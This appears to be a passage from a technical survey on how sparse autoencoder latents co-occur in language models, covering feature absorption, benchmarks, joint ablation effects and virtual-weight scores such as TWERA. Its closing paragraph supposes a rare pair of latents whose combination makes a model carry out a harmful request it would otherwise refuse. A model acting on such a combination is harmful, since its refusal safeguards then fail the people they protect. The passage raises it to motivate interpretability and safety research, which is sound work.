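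## How training the dictionary adds or removes co-occurrence

Pair counts describe latents, which are trained so that a few of them can reconstruct each activation vector. So two features that a model always uses together can become two latents that never fire together, and a single feature can become a group of latents that often fire together.

### A co-occurrence that disappears

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE on artificial data made from four features with perpendicular directions. Feature 0 was present in 25 per cent of examples and the other three in 5 per cent each. Each activation vector was the sum of the directions of the features present. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all four perfectly.

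They then changed the data so that feature 1 appeared only in examples that also contained feature 0, still in 5 per cent of all examples. This made feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child, as with "starts with S" and the word "short". The SAE still recovered features 2 and 3, but latent 0 fired only when feature 0 appeared without feature 1, and the decoder direction of latent 1 became a sum of both features. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction.

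In a million examples, the counts would be as follows.

| | True features 0 and 1 | Latents 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples with the parent | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Examples with the child | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Examples with both | 50,000 | 0 |
| Independence baseline | 12,500 | 10,000 |
| φ | 0.40 | −0.11 |

The features have the strongest positive association that their frequencies allow, while the latents have the strongest negative one.

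### Why the sparsity penalty silences the parent latent

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Let f₀ and f₁ be the directions of the parent and child, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent latent has encoder direction f₀ − δf₁ and decoder direction f₀. The child latent has encoder direction f₁ and decoder direction f₁ + δf₀.

If only the parent feature is present, the parent latent has an activation of 1 and the child latent is silent, so the output is f₀. If both features are present, the child latent has an activation of 1, but the parent latent's activation is only 1 − δ. The output is then

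(1 − δ)f₀ + (f₁ + δf₀) = f₀ + f₁

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one value over another. The L1 penalty does. The activations add up to 2 − δ when both features are present and to 1 when only the parent is, so the average penalty is proportional to

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of examples with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the parent. In the experiment, this falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, when the parent latent is silent.

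The proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer as δ rises, which trainers usually prevent. If the column must have length one, the child latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The total activation when both features are present still falls, from 2 to 1.41, so the incentive remains but is weaker.

Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features with k = 2, which allows an average of two active latents per example. Given the feature probabilities they state, an example contains 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the SAE can represent with one latent each. With full absorption, an example needs only 1.9 latents on average, which is within the limit.

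A dictionary with spare latents can achieve the same reduction in L1 penalty for two independent features. A latent for their combination incurs a penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for two separate latents. This may partly explain why co-occurrence falls as dictionaries get wider.

### Partial absorption and real language models

When Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary, the parent latent sometimes fired alongside the child latent. With both features at a strength of 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22. It fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength dropped to 0.90, and didn't fire at 0.75. The child latent supplies a fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent adds whatever is missing. A threshold of zero would count the first two cases as joint firings, while a threshold of 0.5 would count none.

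In another variation, the child appeared without the parent 5 per cent of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 alongside the child and at 1.00 alone, so most joint firings would pass a moderate threshold. A pair seems to disappear completely only when the hierarchy is nearly perfect, at least in this toy setting.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, distinguish hard absorption, in which the parent latent is inactive when the child latent is active, from soft absorption, in which the parent's activation weakens as the child's gets stronger. They measure hard absorption by how often the parent is active when the child is. For soft absorption, they take inputs with at least one active child and correlate the parent's activation with that of its strongest child. In SAEs trained on images, they found that both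 forms systematically damage the hierarchy. Binary co-occurrence counts can miss soft absorption entirely, because a weakened parent may still exceed the threshold for being counted as active.

Chanin and colleagues studied latents for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on " short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe learned for "starts with S", but it fires so strongly that it contributes about as much of the "S" direction as the main latent normally does. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer significantly affected the model's spelling answer.

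"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language model SAE it tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Its measure counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates the effect on the model's answer, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction.

Decoder directions can help identify these missing pairs. In the toy case, the parent and child latents never fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. A pair with no joint firings and similar directions is a good candidate for absorption. Low similarity doesn't rule out absorption, as the "short" example shows.

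### Several latents for one feature

Training can also create co-occurrence between latents that doesn't reflect co-occurrence between the model's features. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) embedded a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space and trained five standard kinds of SAE on them, each with 256 latents. Each shape stands for one feature whose value varies, as the day of the week does. The SAEs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents. Most of these latents responded to a narrow range of the shape, which overlapped with the ranges of neighbouring latents.

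Suppose 24 latents represent one circular feature. They sit 15 degrees apart, and each fires over a 30-degree arc, so every point on the circle activates two neighbouring latents. If the feature is present on 1 per cent of tokens, neighbours fire together 600 times as often as they would if they were independent, with a φ of 0.50. There are 24 such pairs, and the other 252 pairs never fire together. A clustering algorithm that follows strong links would put all 24 latents in one group, which could look like 24 related features even though the model has only one.

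Engels and colleagues argued that the sparsity penalty favours many narrow latents over two broad ones that fire together. If two perpendicular latents covered a quarter of the circle, their activations would sum to 1.27 on average for points at distance 1 from the centre. For a value halfway between two narrow latents 15 degrees apart, the sum is only 1.009, barely more than the 1 for a single latent pointing exactly at the value. The penalty therefore does little to prevent neighbouring latents from overlapping.

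Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the standard L1 objective favours such narrow latents over a set of directions that spans the feature. In the extreme case, only one latent would fire at a time. One circular feature can therefore produce 24 strongly associated pairs or none, depending on how much the latents' ranges overlap.

If an SAE can use at most k latents at once to represent a d-dimensional feature, the number of latents it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with (d − k)/k. Once k reaches d, d latents are enough. Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE that uses small groups of directions as its basic units and applies sparsity to whole groups. If one group captures the whole circle, counting pairs of groups would remove the 24 artificial pairs.

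### When reconstruction can separate two features

If two features always occur together in the same ratio, their combined contribution always points in one direction, and a single latent can reproduce it perfectly. No amount of such data would show that there are two features. Even if their strengths vary separately, reconstruction may not identify them. Suppose features with directions v and w always occur together, with strengths a and b between 1 and 2. Then

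av + bw = ((2a − b)/3)(2v + w) + ((2b − a)/3)(v + 2w)

The coefficients on the right are never negative, so two latents that each mix both features reconstruct the data as well as two that each represent a single feature. To separate the features, the SAE needs examples in which one occurs without the other, or a further assumption about what the latents should look like.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give a condition on how often features may occur together. They write the data as X = HV, where each row of X is an activation vector, each row of V is the direction of one of n true features, and H holds the strength of each feature on each token. For every ordered pair of features i and j, they take the share of tokens with i that also have j. The largest of these shares is ρ₂, and the condition is that

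ρ₂ ≪ 1/√n

Here n is the unknown number of features in the model, not the number of SAE latents. The theorem also requires that each token has only a few features, that features are reasonably strong when present, and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. Under these conditions, the data approximately determine the feature directions, except for their order and scale, though a feature may still be split into several parts.

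In a simulation with 256 features, Chen and colleagues found that the share of features their training method recovered fell sharply as ρ₂ approached 1/√n, or 6.25 per cent.

Real text almost certainly violates the condition. A child feature always occurs with its parent, so ρ₂ is 1 in any strict hierarchy. Independent features can violate it too. If feature j is present on 10 per cent of all tokens, it is also present on 10 per cent of the tokens with an independent feature i, which exceeds the threshold once there are more than 100 features. Recovery may still succeed in such cases, but the theorem can't guarantee it for SAEs trained on language models.

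### Results when the true features are known

The SynthSAEBench benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is designed to break the condition, so it can test how SAEs perform when the condition fails. It has 16,384 artificial features in a 768-dimensional space, with an average of 34 present per example. 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees in which a child can occur only with its parent, and children of the same parent never occur together. Features also have weaker random correlations with each other.

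The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction. They then calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most of the information the SAEs missed was present in the activations.

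The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the input from each of several nested portions of the dictionary. This encourages general features to appear in the first portion, where more specific latents are not available to absorb them.

Pair counts can be far off even when latents have an F1 of 0.88. In the first absorption experiment, the parent latent has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 80 per cent, for an F1 of 0.89, yet it misses every joint occurrence with its child. By contrast, two latents that each had a recall of 88 per cent and missed their features independently would capture 77 per cent of the joint occurrences. The accuracy of pair counts depends on whether the errors fall on tokens where both features are present, which a score for single latents doesn't measure.

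Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, so a less sparse SAE is less likely to lose real joint firings but more likely to add false ones. Stronger correlations between features allowed most SAEs to explain more of the variance but slightly lowered their F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to latents that mix correlated features. If one latent represents both features in a pair, the counts omit their co-occurrence because they only include pairs of different latents.

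Because the benchmark records which features are present in each example, a researcher could use it to test pair counts directly, by comparing the φ of two features with the φ of their matching latents. Children of the same parent would be especially easy to test, because every joint firing of their latents would be an error.

### An encoder that picks latents one at a time

A standard SAE computes all its latent activations in one step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on the remainder.

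After matching pursuit picks a latent and subtracts its contribution, the remainder is perpendicular to that latent, so another latent with nearly the same direction can explain little of it. For a value halfway between two of the 24 latents on the circle, a standard SAE may activate both neighbours. Matching pursuit picks one of them, and if it picks another latent for this feature, that latent will be about 90 degrees from the first. The two methods can therefore make different pairs of latents fire together, even with the same model and feature.

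To compare the co-occurrence patterns of different SAEs, Costa and colleagues calculate the effective rank of ZᵀZ, where Z has one row per input and contains activation strengths. This resembles the matrix of pair counts C, except that strong joint firings count for more. They divide the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where λᵢ are the scaled eigenvalues. The result is low if a few patterns of joint activity dominate and high if activity is spread over many patterns. For the toy corpus of three tokens in the first section, with every activation set to 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are 5.73, 2.27 and 1. The effective rank is about 2.4, out of a maximum of 3 for three tokens.

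In vision models, the effective rank of matching pursuit SAEs grew steadily as they used more latents per input, while that of standard SAEs soon levelled off. Costa and colleagues conclude that matching pursuit finds additional structure in the representations. But in a small language model trained on children's stories, the matching pursuit SAE's effective rank rose, peaked and then fell. The ReLU SAE's declined and then levelled off. The TopK SAE's fell slowly until the number of latents per input exceeded the number used in training, then dropped sharply.

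A higher effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that the joint firings reflect the model's features better. On an artificial tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, matching pursuit exactly recovered the features when their directions had little or no correlation, while ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. On SynthSAEBench, where many features share fewer dimensions, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit fits accidental overlaps between feature directions. Latents it picks for this reason would also add varied joint firings, and could raise the effective rank without representing anything in the model.

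### Which latents recur across training runs

If a pair of latents reflects the model, it should reappear in an SAE trained with a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and *Position* found that frequent latents are more likely to reappear.

The training method also affects how often latents recur across seeds. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B with three seeds per method, and counted a latent as recurring if both other runs had one with a similar direction. TopK latents recurred least often. L1 latents recurred most often in three of four comparisons, and in the fourth the researchers' own method, which adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires, had the highest rate. These comparisons cover only the 0.3 or 0.05 per cent of latents with the strongest or most distinctive peaks, about 200 or 33 in a dictionary of 66,000,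 so they provide little evidence about the rare, weak latents that are most likely to change.

A pair of latents can recur in a second training run only if both of its members do. Suppose 80 per cent of frequent latents and 30 per cent of rare ones recur, independently of each other. Then both members would recur in 64 per cent of frequent pairs but only 9 per cent of rare pairs.

Even latents that match closely in direction can fire on different inputs. If a second run rotates the 24 latents on the circle by 7.5 degrees, each has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its nearest counterpart but shares only 75 per cent of its firings. Checking whether a co-occurrence recurs therefore requires counting the pairs again in each run, as well as matching the latents.

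### Active sets that change with small edits

With a single trained SAE, the set of active latents can also change more than the meaning of the text seems to. For example, Bolik and colleagues found that a noun lost 20 to 60 per cent of its latents when adjectives were added. Losing 20 per cent of a large set of latents removes about 36 per cent of its pairs, and losing 60 per cent removes about 84 per cent.

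Absorption probably isn't the main cause of these losses, though it could explain some of them, since "yellow shovel" might activate a specific latent in place of a general one. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption. They also think interference between overlapping latent directions is too weak to explain the losses on its own.

Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to the preceding layers and found that about 60 per cent of the latents lost in the middle layers had fired earlier, usually on the noun itself. The model may already have used the information by the layer where the latent is missing. A pair count from that layer alone would record no joint firing, even if both latents had fired together a few layers earlier.

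These changes affect rare pairs most. Two latents that fire together on thousands of tokens do so in many different phrases, so the effect of wording averages out. If two rare latents fire together only three times, all three may come from similar phrases, and one extra adjective in each could have reduced the count to zero. A second SAE might lack one of the latents.

To study a few particular pairs of features, a researcher can detect the features with linear probes instead of latents. Chanin and colleagues' probes detected first letters directly from the activations and performed better than any SAE latent they tested. A probe for each feature would identify the tokens where both are present, and the researcher could then check which latents fire there. The probes require labelled examples of both features, so this method is practical for testing particular pairs but not for searching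 a whole dictionary.

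## Which co-occurrences affect the model's output

Researchers can use a table of counts to calculate how often two latents fire together and how strongly they are associated after correcting for how often each one fires. To measure the effect on the output that exists only because both latents are active, they have to intervene on the model.

### Defining the joint effect

Choose a number Y that describes the output on a token, such as the logit of the correct next token. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate token before it turns the scores into probabilities. To remove a latent, subtract its activation times its decoder direction from the activation vector, and leave everything else unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Write Y(−A) for the output without latent A, Y(−B) for the output without B, and Y(−A−B) for the output without either. The joint effect is the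 fall in Y from removing both, minus the falls from removing each alone:

joint effect = [Y − Y(−A−B)] − [Y − Y(−A)] − [Y − Y(−B)]

The next table takes two of the invented pairs from the discussion of association and adds invented effects on a logit.

| | Two dense latents | Two rare latents nearly always together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint firings per million tokens | 152,000 | 90 |
| φ | 0 | 0.90 |
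| Fall from removing the first latent | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fall from removing the second latent | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fall from removing both | 0.5 | 2 |
| Joint effect | 0 | 2 |

Each dense latent affects the output independently of the other. Either rare latent can substitute for the other, so removing only one doesn't change the output. Their strong association doesn't guarantee this redundancy. If removing either rare latent alone lowered the logit by 1, and removing both lowered it by 2, φ would still be 0.90 but the joint effect would be zero.

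A tiny joint effect can also add up if the pair co-occurs often. If the dense pair had a joint effect of 0.002, the effect would total 304 over a million tokens, compared with 180 for the rare pair. The dense pair would then have the larger total effect, even though the rare pair has a larger effect on each token where it occurs.

The result also depends on the choice of Y. Suppose two latents each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, which without them equals the logit of the only wrong answer. Their joint effect on the logit is zero. But the probability of the right answer is 98 per cent with both latents, 88 per cent with one and 50 per cent with neither. The joint effect on the probability is therefore 28 percentage points.

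### Why the interaction needs a later non-linear step

The SAE's decoder adds up the contributions of its latents, so removing latent A subtracts the same vector whether or not latent B is present. If the rest of the model only took weighted sums and added constants, this subtraction would always change the output by the same amount, and Ma and colleagues prove that the two latents could not interact. Two latents in one layer can therefore interact only through a later nonlinear step, such as an attention pattern, a neuron's threshold, the rescaling of activations or the final conversion to probabilities.

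Suppose a later neuron receives input a from latent A and input b from latent B, and outputs a + b − 1.5 if that is positive and zero otherwise. When a and b are both 1, it outputs 0.5, and it acts like a logical AND because removing either latent, or both, lowers the output to zero. The joint effect is the drop from removing both latents minus the drops from removing each one alone, which is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. If a later component instead outputs a + b, capped at 1, then with the same inputs removing one latent changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1, so the joint effect is +1.

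For smooth functions, a formula from Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, gives the size of the interaction. They derive it for one component and everything that bypasses it, but the same algebra works for two latents:

joint effect = −uᵀHv

Here u and v are the two latents' contributions to the activation vector, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y, averaged over the states between having both latents and having neither. H is zero if the rest of the model is linear. If H stays about the same, halving both activations cuts the joint effect to a quarter. The formula doesn't include the pair's frequency or its φ.

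Two findings by Ma and colleagues fit this account. When they removed only half of each latent's contribution, single effects usually explained a larger share of the change in output. Interactions also tended to be weaker in later layers, where fewer non-linear steps remain. They saw the same decline when they replaced the latents' contributions with random mixtures of them, so at least part of it comes from the rest of the model, not the SAE.

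### How large measured joint effects are

In their removal tests on the 16 most active latents, Ma and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the output was left unexplained by the sum of the latents' individual effects. The median unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it was about 2 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for random mixtures of the same contributions, so the effects of SAE latents are closer to additive than those of arbitrary directions.

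Interactions were much larger when the researchers added directions to the model than when they removed ones already present. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published SAE directions on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Adding up single effects left 64 per cent of the variation in the overall response unexplained, and including pairs lowered this to 39 per cent. The interactions may be larger because steering creates combinations that rarely or never occur in ordinary text.

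On a token with 64 active latents, the 16 strongest form only 120 of the 2,016 pairs. The test therefore left out most joint firings, those involving at least one weaker latent, although the formula above suggests that their joint effects are usually small.

Components that co-occur equally often can have very different joint effects on a model's output. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, are an example. Every head runs on every token, so all pairs of heads co-occur equally often, but their joint effects differ when GPT-2 small has to choose the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing eleven main and backup heads together lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while their individual effects add up to only 0.67. Removing a random set of the same size had an effect roughly equal to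 the sum of the individual effects.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found similar differences among the backup heads when they replaced heads' outputs with outputs from another sentence. Replacing one backup head lowered the preference by 0.05 normally, but by 0.31 once they had also replaced the main name-choosing heads, a joint effect of 0.26. For three other heads that earlier work had labelled as backups, the joint effect with the main heads was at most 0.02 in either direction.

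The sign of a joint effect is easy to misread. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) looked for redundancy in pairs of neurons where removing both had a larger effect than the sum of the single removals. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biology model, treats a smaller joint effect as redundancy. Removing three features together had less effect than the sum in 94.1 per cent of cases and more in 0.14 per cent. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But joint removal also has less effect than the sum for the AND neuron above, so this pattern can't rule out such gates.

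### Discounting links between latents that rarely meet

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the virtual weight between two latents in different layers by summing the earlier latent's decoder directions for the layers in between, then taking the inner product of that sum with the later latent's encoder direction. Almost every pair has some virtual weight because all latents share the residual stream, and this includes the many pairs that never fire together.

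Their solution is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents fire together. Let Vᵢⱼ be the virtual weight from latent i to latent j, let aᵢ and aⱼ be their activations, and let E stand for the average over tokens. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = E[1(aⱼ > 0) aᵢ] · Vᵢⱼ

where 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 when the later latent fires and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average strength of the direct link over the corpus. Ameisen and colleagues also define a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where the later latent fires strongly, because weak firings are often hard to interpret:

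TWERA = (E[aⱼaᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) · Vᵢⱼ

Suppose an earlier latent always fires at 2 and has links to three later latents, which always fire at 1. The corpus has a million tokens.

| Later latent | Virtual weight | Its firings | Joint firings | ERA | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Rare | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Never fires with the earlier latent | 5 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

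Both measures discard the largest weight but rank the other two differently. ERA is 100 times larger for the common latent because that latent fires with the earlier one more often. TWERA is 10 times larger for the rare latent because dividing by E[aⱼ] removes the later latent's own frequency. Whether effects appear concentrated in frequent pairs therefore depends on the measure.

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a latent in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest raw weights connected it to unrelated latents. Ranking the connections by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a latent for ultimate frisbee.

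They also describe two weaknesses of TWERA. It gives some extremely small virtual weights a high score because their latents fire together very often, so the score partly reflects co-occurrence instead of connection. It also handles inhibition badly, since it gives a score of zero to any link through which one latent always silences another. Both scores leave out links that pass through attention.

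Neither score measures the joint effect of two latents. Two latents in the same layer have no virtual weight between them because neither comes before the other. Both formulas include co-occurrence as a factor, so high scores for frequent pairs are not independent evidence that those pairs matter.

### A test on latents that look alike

If TWERA picks out real connections, it should help predict what a latent does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026). Their first example was a pair of latents that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing the second latent changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the first did not change it. Measured by TWERA, the first latent's strongest downstream connections are to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and the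 second's are to latents for naming colours. The researchers therefore tried a prompt asking for the hex value of green, and suppressing the first latent changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. In the scores below, 0 means that it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

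| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
| --- | --- |
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Text and its top downstream latents by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The downstream latents helped more than the promoted tokens did, but the best score is still closer to chance than to perfect. Ten groups are also too few to estimate the improvement precisely. No condition listed downstream latents by raw virtual weight, so the test can't show how much of the benefit came from weighting by co-occurrence and how much came from seeing any downstream latents.

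### Every virtual weight in a one-layer transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives the most complete measurement of which links matter. Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which is small enough to examine nearly in full. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to replace its multilayer perceptron, then multiplied the weight matrices to get every direct link between input tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output logits.

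The input side has 5,120 entries, one for each vocabulary token and one for each of 1,024 positions, and the model has four attention heads. These sizes determine the number of virtual weights.

| Link | Size | Virtual weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Input to latents | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Latents to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Input to logits through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
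| Input to latents through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Which inputs attend to which | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 million |

There are about 331 million links in total, over 100 times the number of original parameters. None of them connects two latents in the same layer, so the experiment doesn't measure joint effects of the kind defined above. It does show how unevenly effects are spread over the possible connections.

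Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If a is the list of the weight's contributions to the logits and p is the list of output probabilities, it is

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

where Varₚ is the variance of the contributions across candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to logit j from a source with activation s, this becomes ½w² E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]. A large weight therefore has little effect if its source rarely fires or its target is never a plausible next token. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness.

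In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight is harmful, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness drops "utions" and moves the correct "E" to second place.

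The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 8.32.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

Most virtual weights are expendable on average, but many are not. Keeping only 1 per cent of them, about as many as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. That corresponds to about 158 million weights in total, though many of these are too weak to distinguish from zero.

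The benefit is more concentrated than this figure suggests. About 2.4 per cent of weights account for 90 per cent of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. But 2.4 per cent of the 331 million weights is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of original parameters. The estimate also rests on only about 190 weights in the sample. If a few weights are exceptionally helpful, the sample could easily have missed them, in which case the true concentration would be higher.

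Pruning can keep a link whose source is rare, even though both scores average over all tokens. Removing 85 per cent of the weights discards those with an effectiveness below 0.8 billionths of a nat. A link that shifted the output by 1 nat on just one of the 537 million tokens would average 1.9 billionths, so it would survive. Pruning would remove a link with large effects only if those effects never appeared in the corpus.

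Some effective links prevent a latent from firing. One latent fires on line breaks in computer code, and its most effective inputs include negative weights from other kinds of blank space, which stop it from firing on the wrong tokens. A count of joint firings would miss these weights because they act when the latent doesn't fire. Turner and colleagues found them by recalculating whether the latent would have fired without each weight.

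### Whether correlation predicts causal effect

Balcells and colleagues tested whether statistical similarity between latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small reflects causation. For each of their four similarity measures, they sorted latent pairs into ten bands by similarity and drew ten random pairs per band from each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers. They set the latent in the earlier layer to zero, added back the SAE's reconstruction error and recorded how much the activation of the latent in the later layer changed on average.

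The mean change rose with similarity for all four measures, but the relationship was weak, especially for Jaccard similarity. Removing only one latent at a time could partly explain the weak relationship. If either of two lower latents is enough to activate an upper one, removing just one changes nothing, so a strongly correlated pair can wrongly appear causally unrelated. The joint effect would reveal the connection because it measures the change when both lower latents are removed.

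The experiment sampled equally from each similarity band, which can show whether similarity predicts effect but not whether a few pairs account for most of the total effect. Nearly all of the 6 billion cross-layer pairs have a similarity close to zero. Even if each of those pairs has a very small effect, together they could have a larger effect than the few strongly correlated pairs. The experiment also measured changes in the next layer's latents, which may never affect the model's output.

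### Appearing together and computing together

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, objects that co-occurrence shows which features appear together but not how the model combines them. "Fire" often appears with both "hearth" and "forest", and the two pair counts can be equal even though the first pair suggests comfort and the second an emergency.

To look for such combinations, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents. This network has a linear part and a part that multiplies latents together. It reduced the error by 23 per cent, but the products supplied only 4.5 per cent of the correction. When Claflin trained the SAE and the second network together, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9 per cent, and adding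 the products raised the reduction to only 51.9 per cent.

Claflin's evidence that combinations affect behaviour comes from one unit in a further SAE trained on the second network. Changing its activation affected formal and casual words differently depending on how emotional they were (p = 0.027). But this is weak evidence, because Claflin picked the unit from 7,500 for responding most strongly to the same two properties. The objection to co-occurrence doesn't depend on this result, since the formula for the joint effect doesn't include how often the pair occurs together. Claflin's figures also suggest that most of what a standard SAE misses is linear.

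*PolySAE*'s decoder learns interactions among pairs and triples of latents, so "star" and "coffee" together can produce something neither contributes alone, such as Starbucks. The strength of the pair interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the pairs fired together. In an ordinary SAE, the covariance of latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same frequencies, as expected, because covariance largely measures joint firing.

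The 0.06 suggests that frequent pairs don't interact more strongly than rare ones. However, these interactions help to reconstruct an activation vector and may not match how later layers use it. The decoder derives every pair's interaction from a small set of shared directions, so its values for pairs that rarely fire together are mostly extrapolations.

### Do uneven frequencies concentrate the effect?

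A pair's contribution to the model's average behaviour is how often both latents fire together multiplied by the average size of their combined effect when they do. Because firing frequencies are uneven, a small share of pairs accounts for a large share of joint firings. Whether those pairs also account for a large share of the total contribution depends on how effect size changes with frequency.

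The concentration rule from the discussion of firing frequencies can be extended to cover joint effects. In the illustrative dictionary of 16,384 independent latents, pairs within the most frequent 1 per cent of latents make up 0.01 per cent of all pairs but account for about 10 per cent of joint firings. The table shows their share of the total joint effect under three assumptions.

| If one pair fires together 100 times less often than another, its joint effect each time is | Share of total effect from pairs within the top 1% of latents |
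| --- | --- |
| the same | 10% |
| 10 times as large | 0.5% |
| 100 times as large | 0.01% |

In the last case, every pair contributes equally, so frequency does not concentrate the effect in a few pairs. The *PolySAE* correlation supports the first row, but a correlation over such uneven frequencies depends heavily on the few most frequent pairs. There is also reason to expect rarer pairs to have larger effects, because many firings of dense latents are weak and the joint effect shrinks with both activations. If two dense latents typically fire at a tenth of the strength of two rare ones, their joint effect would be about a hundredth as large for the same curvature.

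Interactions between features that often occur together may be more likely to serve a purpose, because the model is trained on those combinations more often. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a small network trained on two sets of features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. Training did not penalize these weights because the features they connected never occurred together.

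The evidence suggests that, for average behaviour on ordinary text, the effect on the model's output is somewhat concentrated in a small share of pairs. The effects of single latents explain most of the variation in the tests by Ma and colleagues, and a small share of virtual weights provides most of the benefit in the one-layer model. Predicting average loss therefore probably doesn't require most pairs. But the important pairs may number in the millions, and choosing them by raw count would include many pairs of dense latents that have almost no joint effect.

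### Rare pairs with large consequences

Average loss is a poor guide when one bad output matters more than thousands of slightly worse predictions. Suppose two latents fire together on one token in 100 million, and only their combination makes a model carry out a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Even if their joint effect on the loss were 5 nats, the average would change by only 0.00000005 nats per token. The combination would still occur about 10,000 times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens daily.

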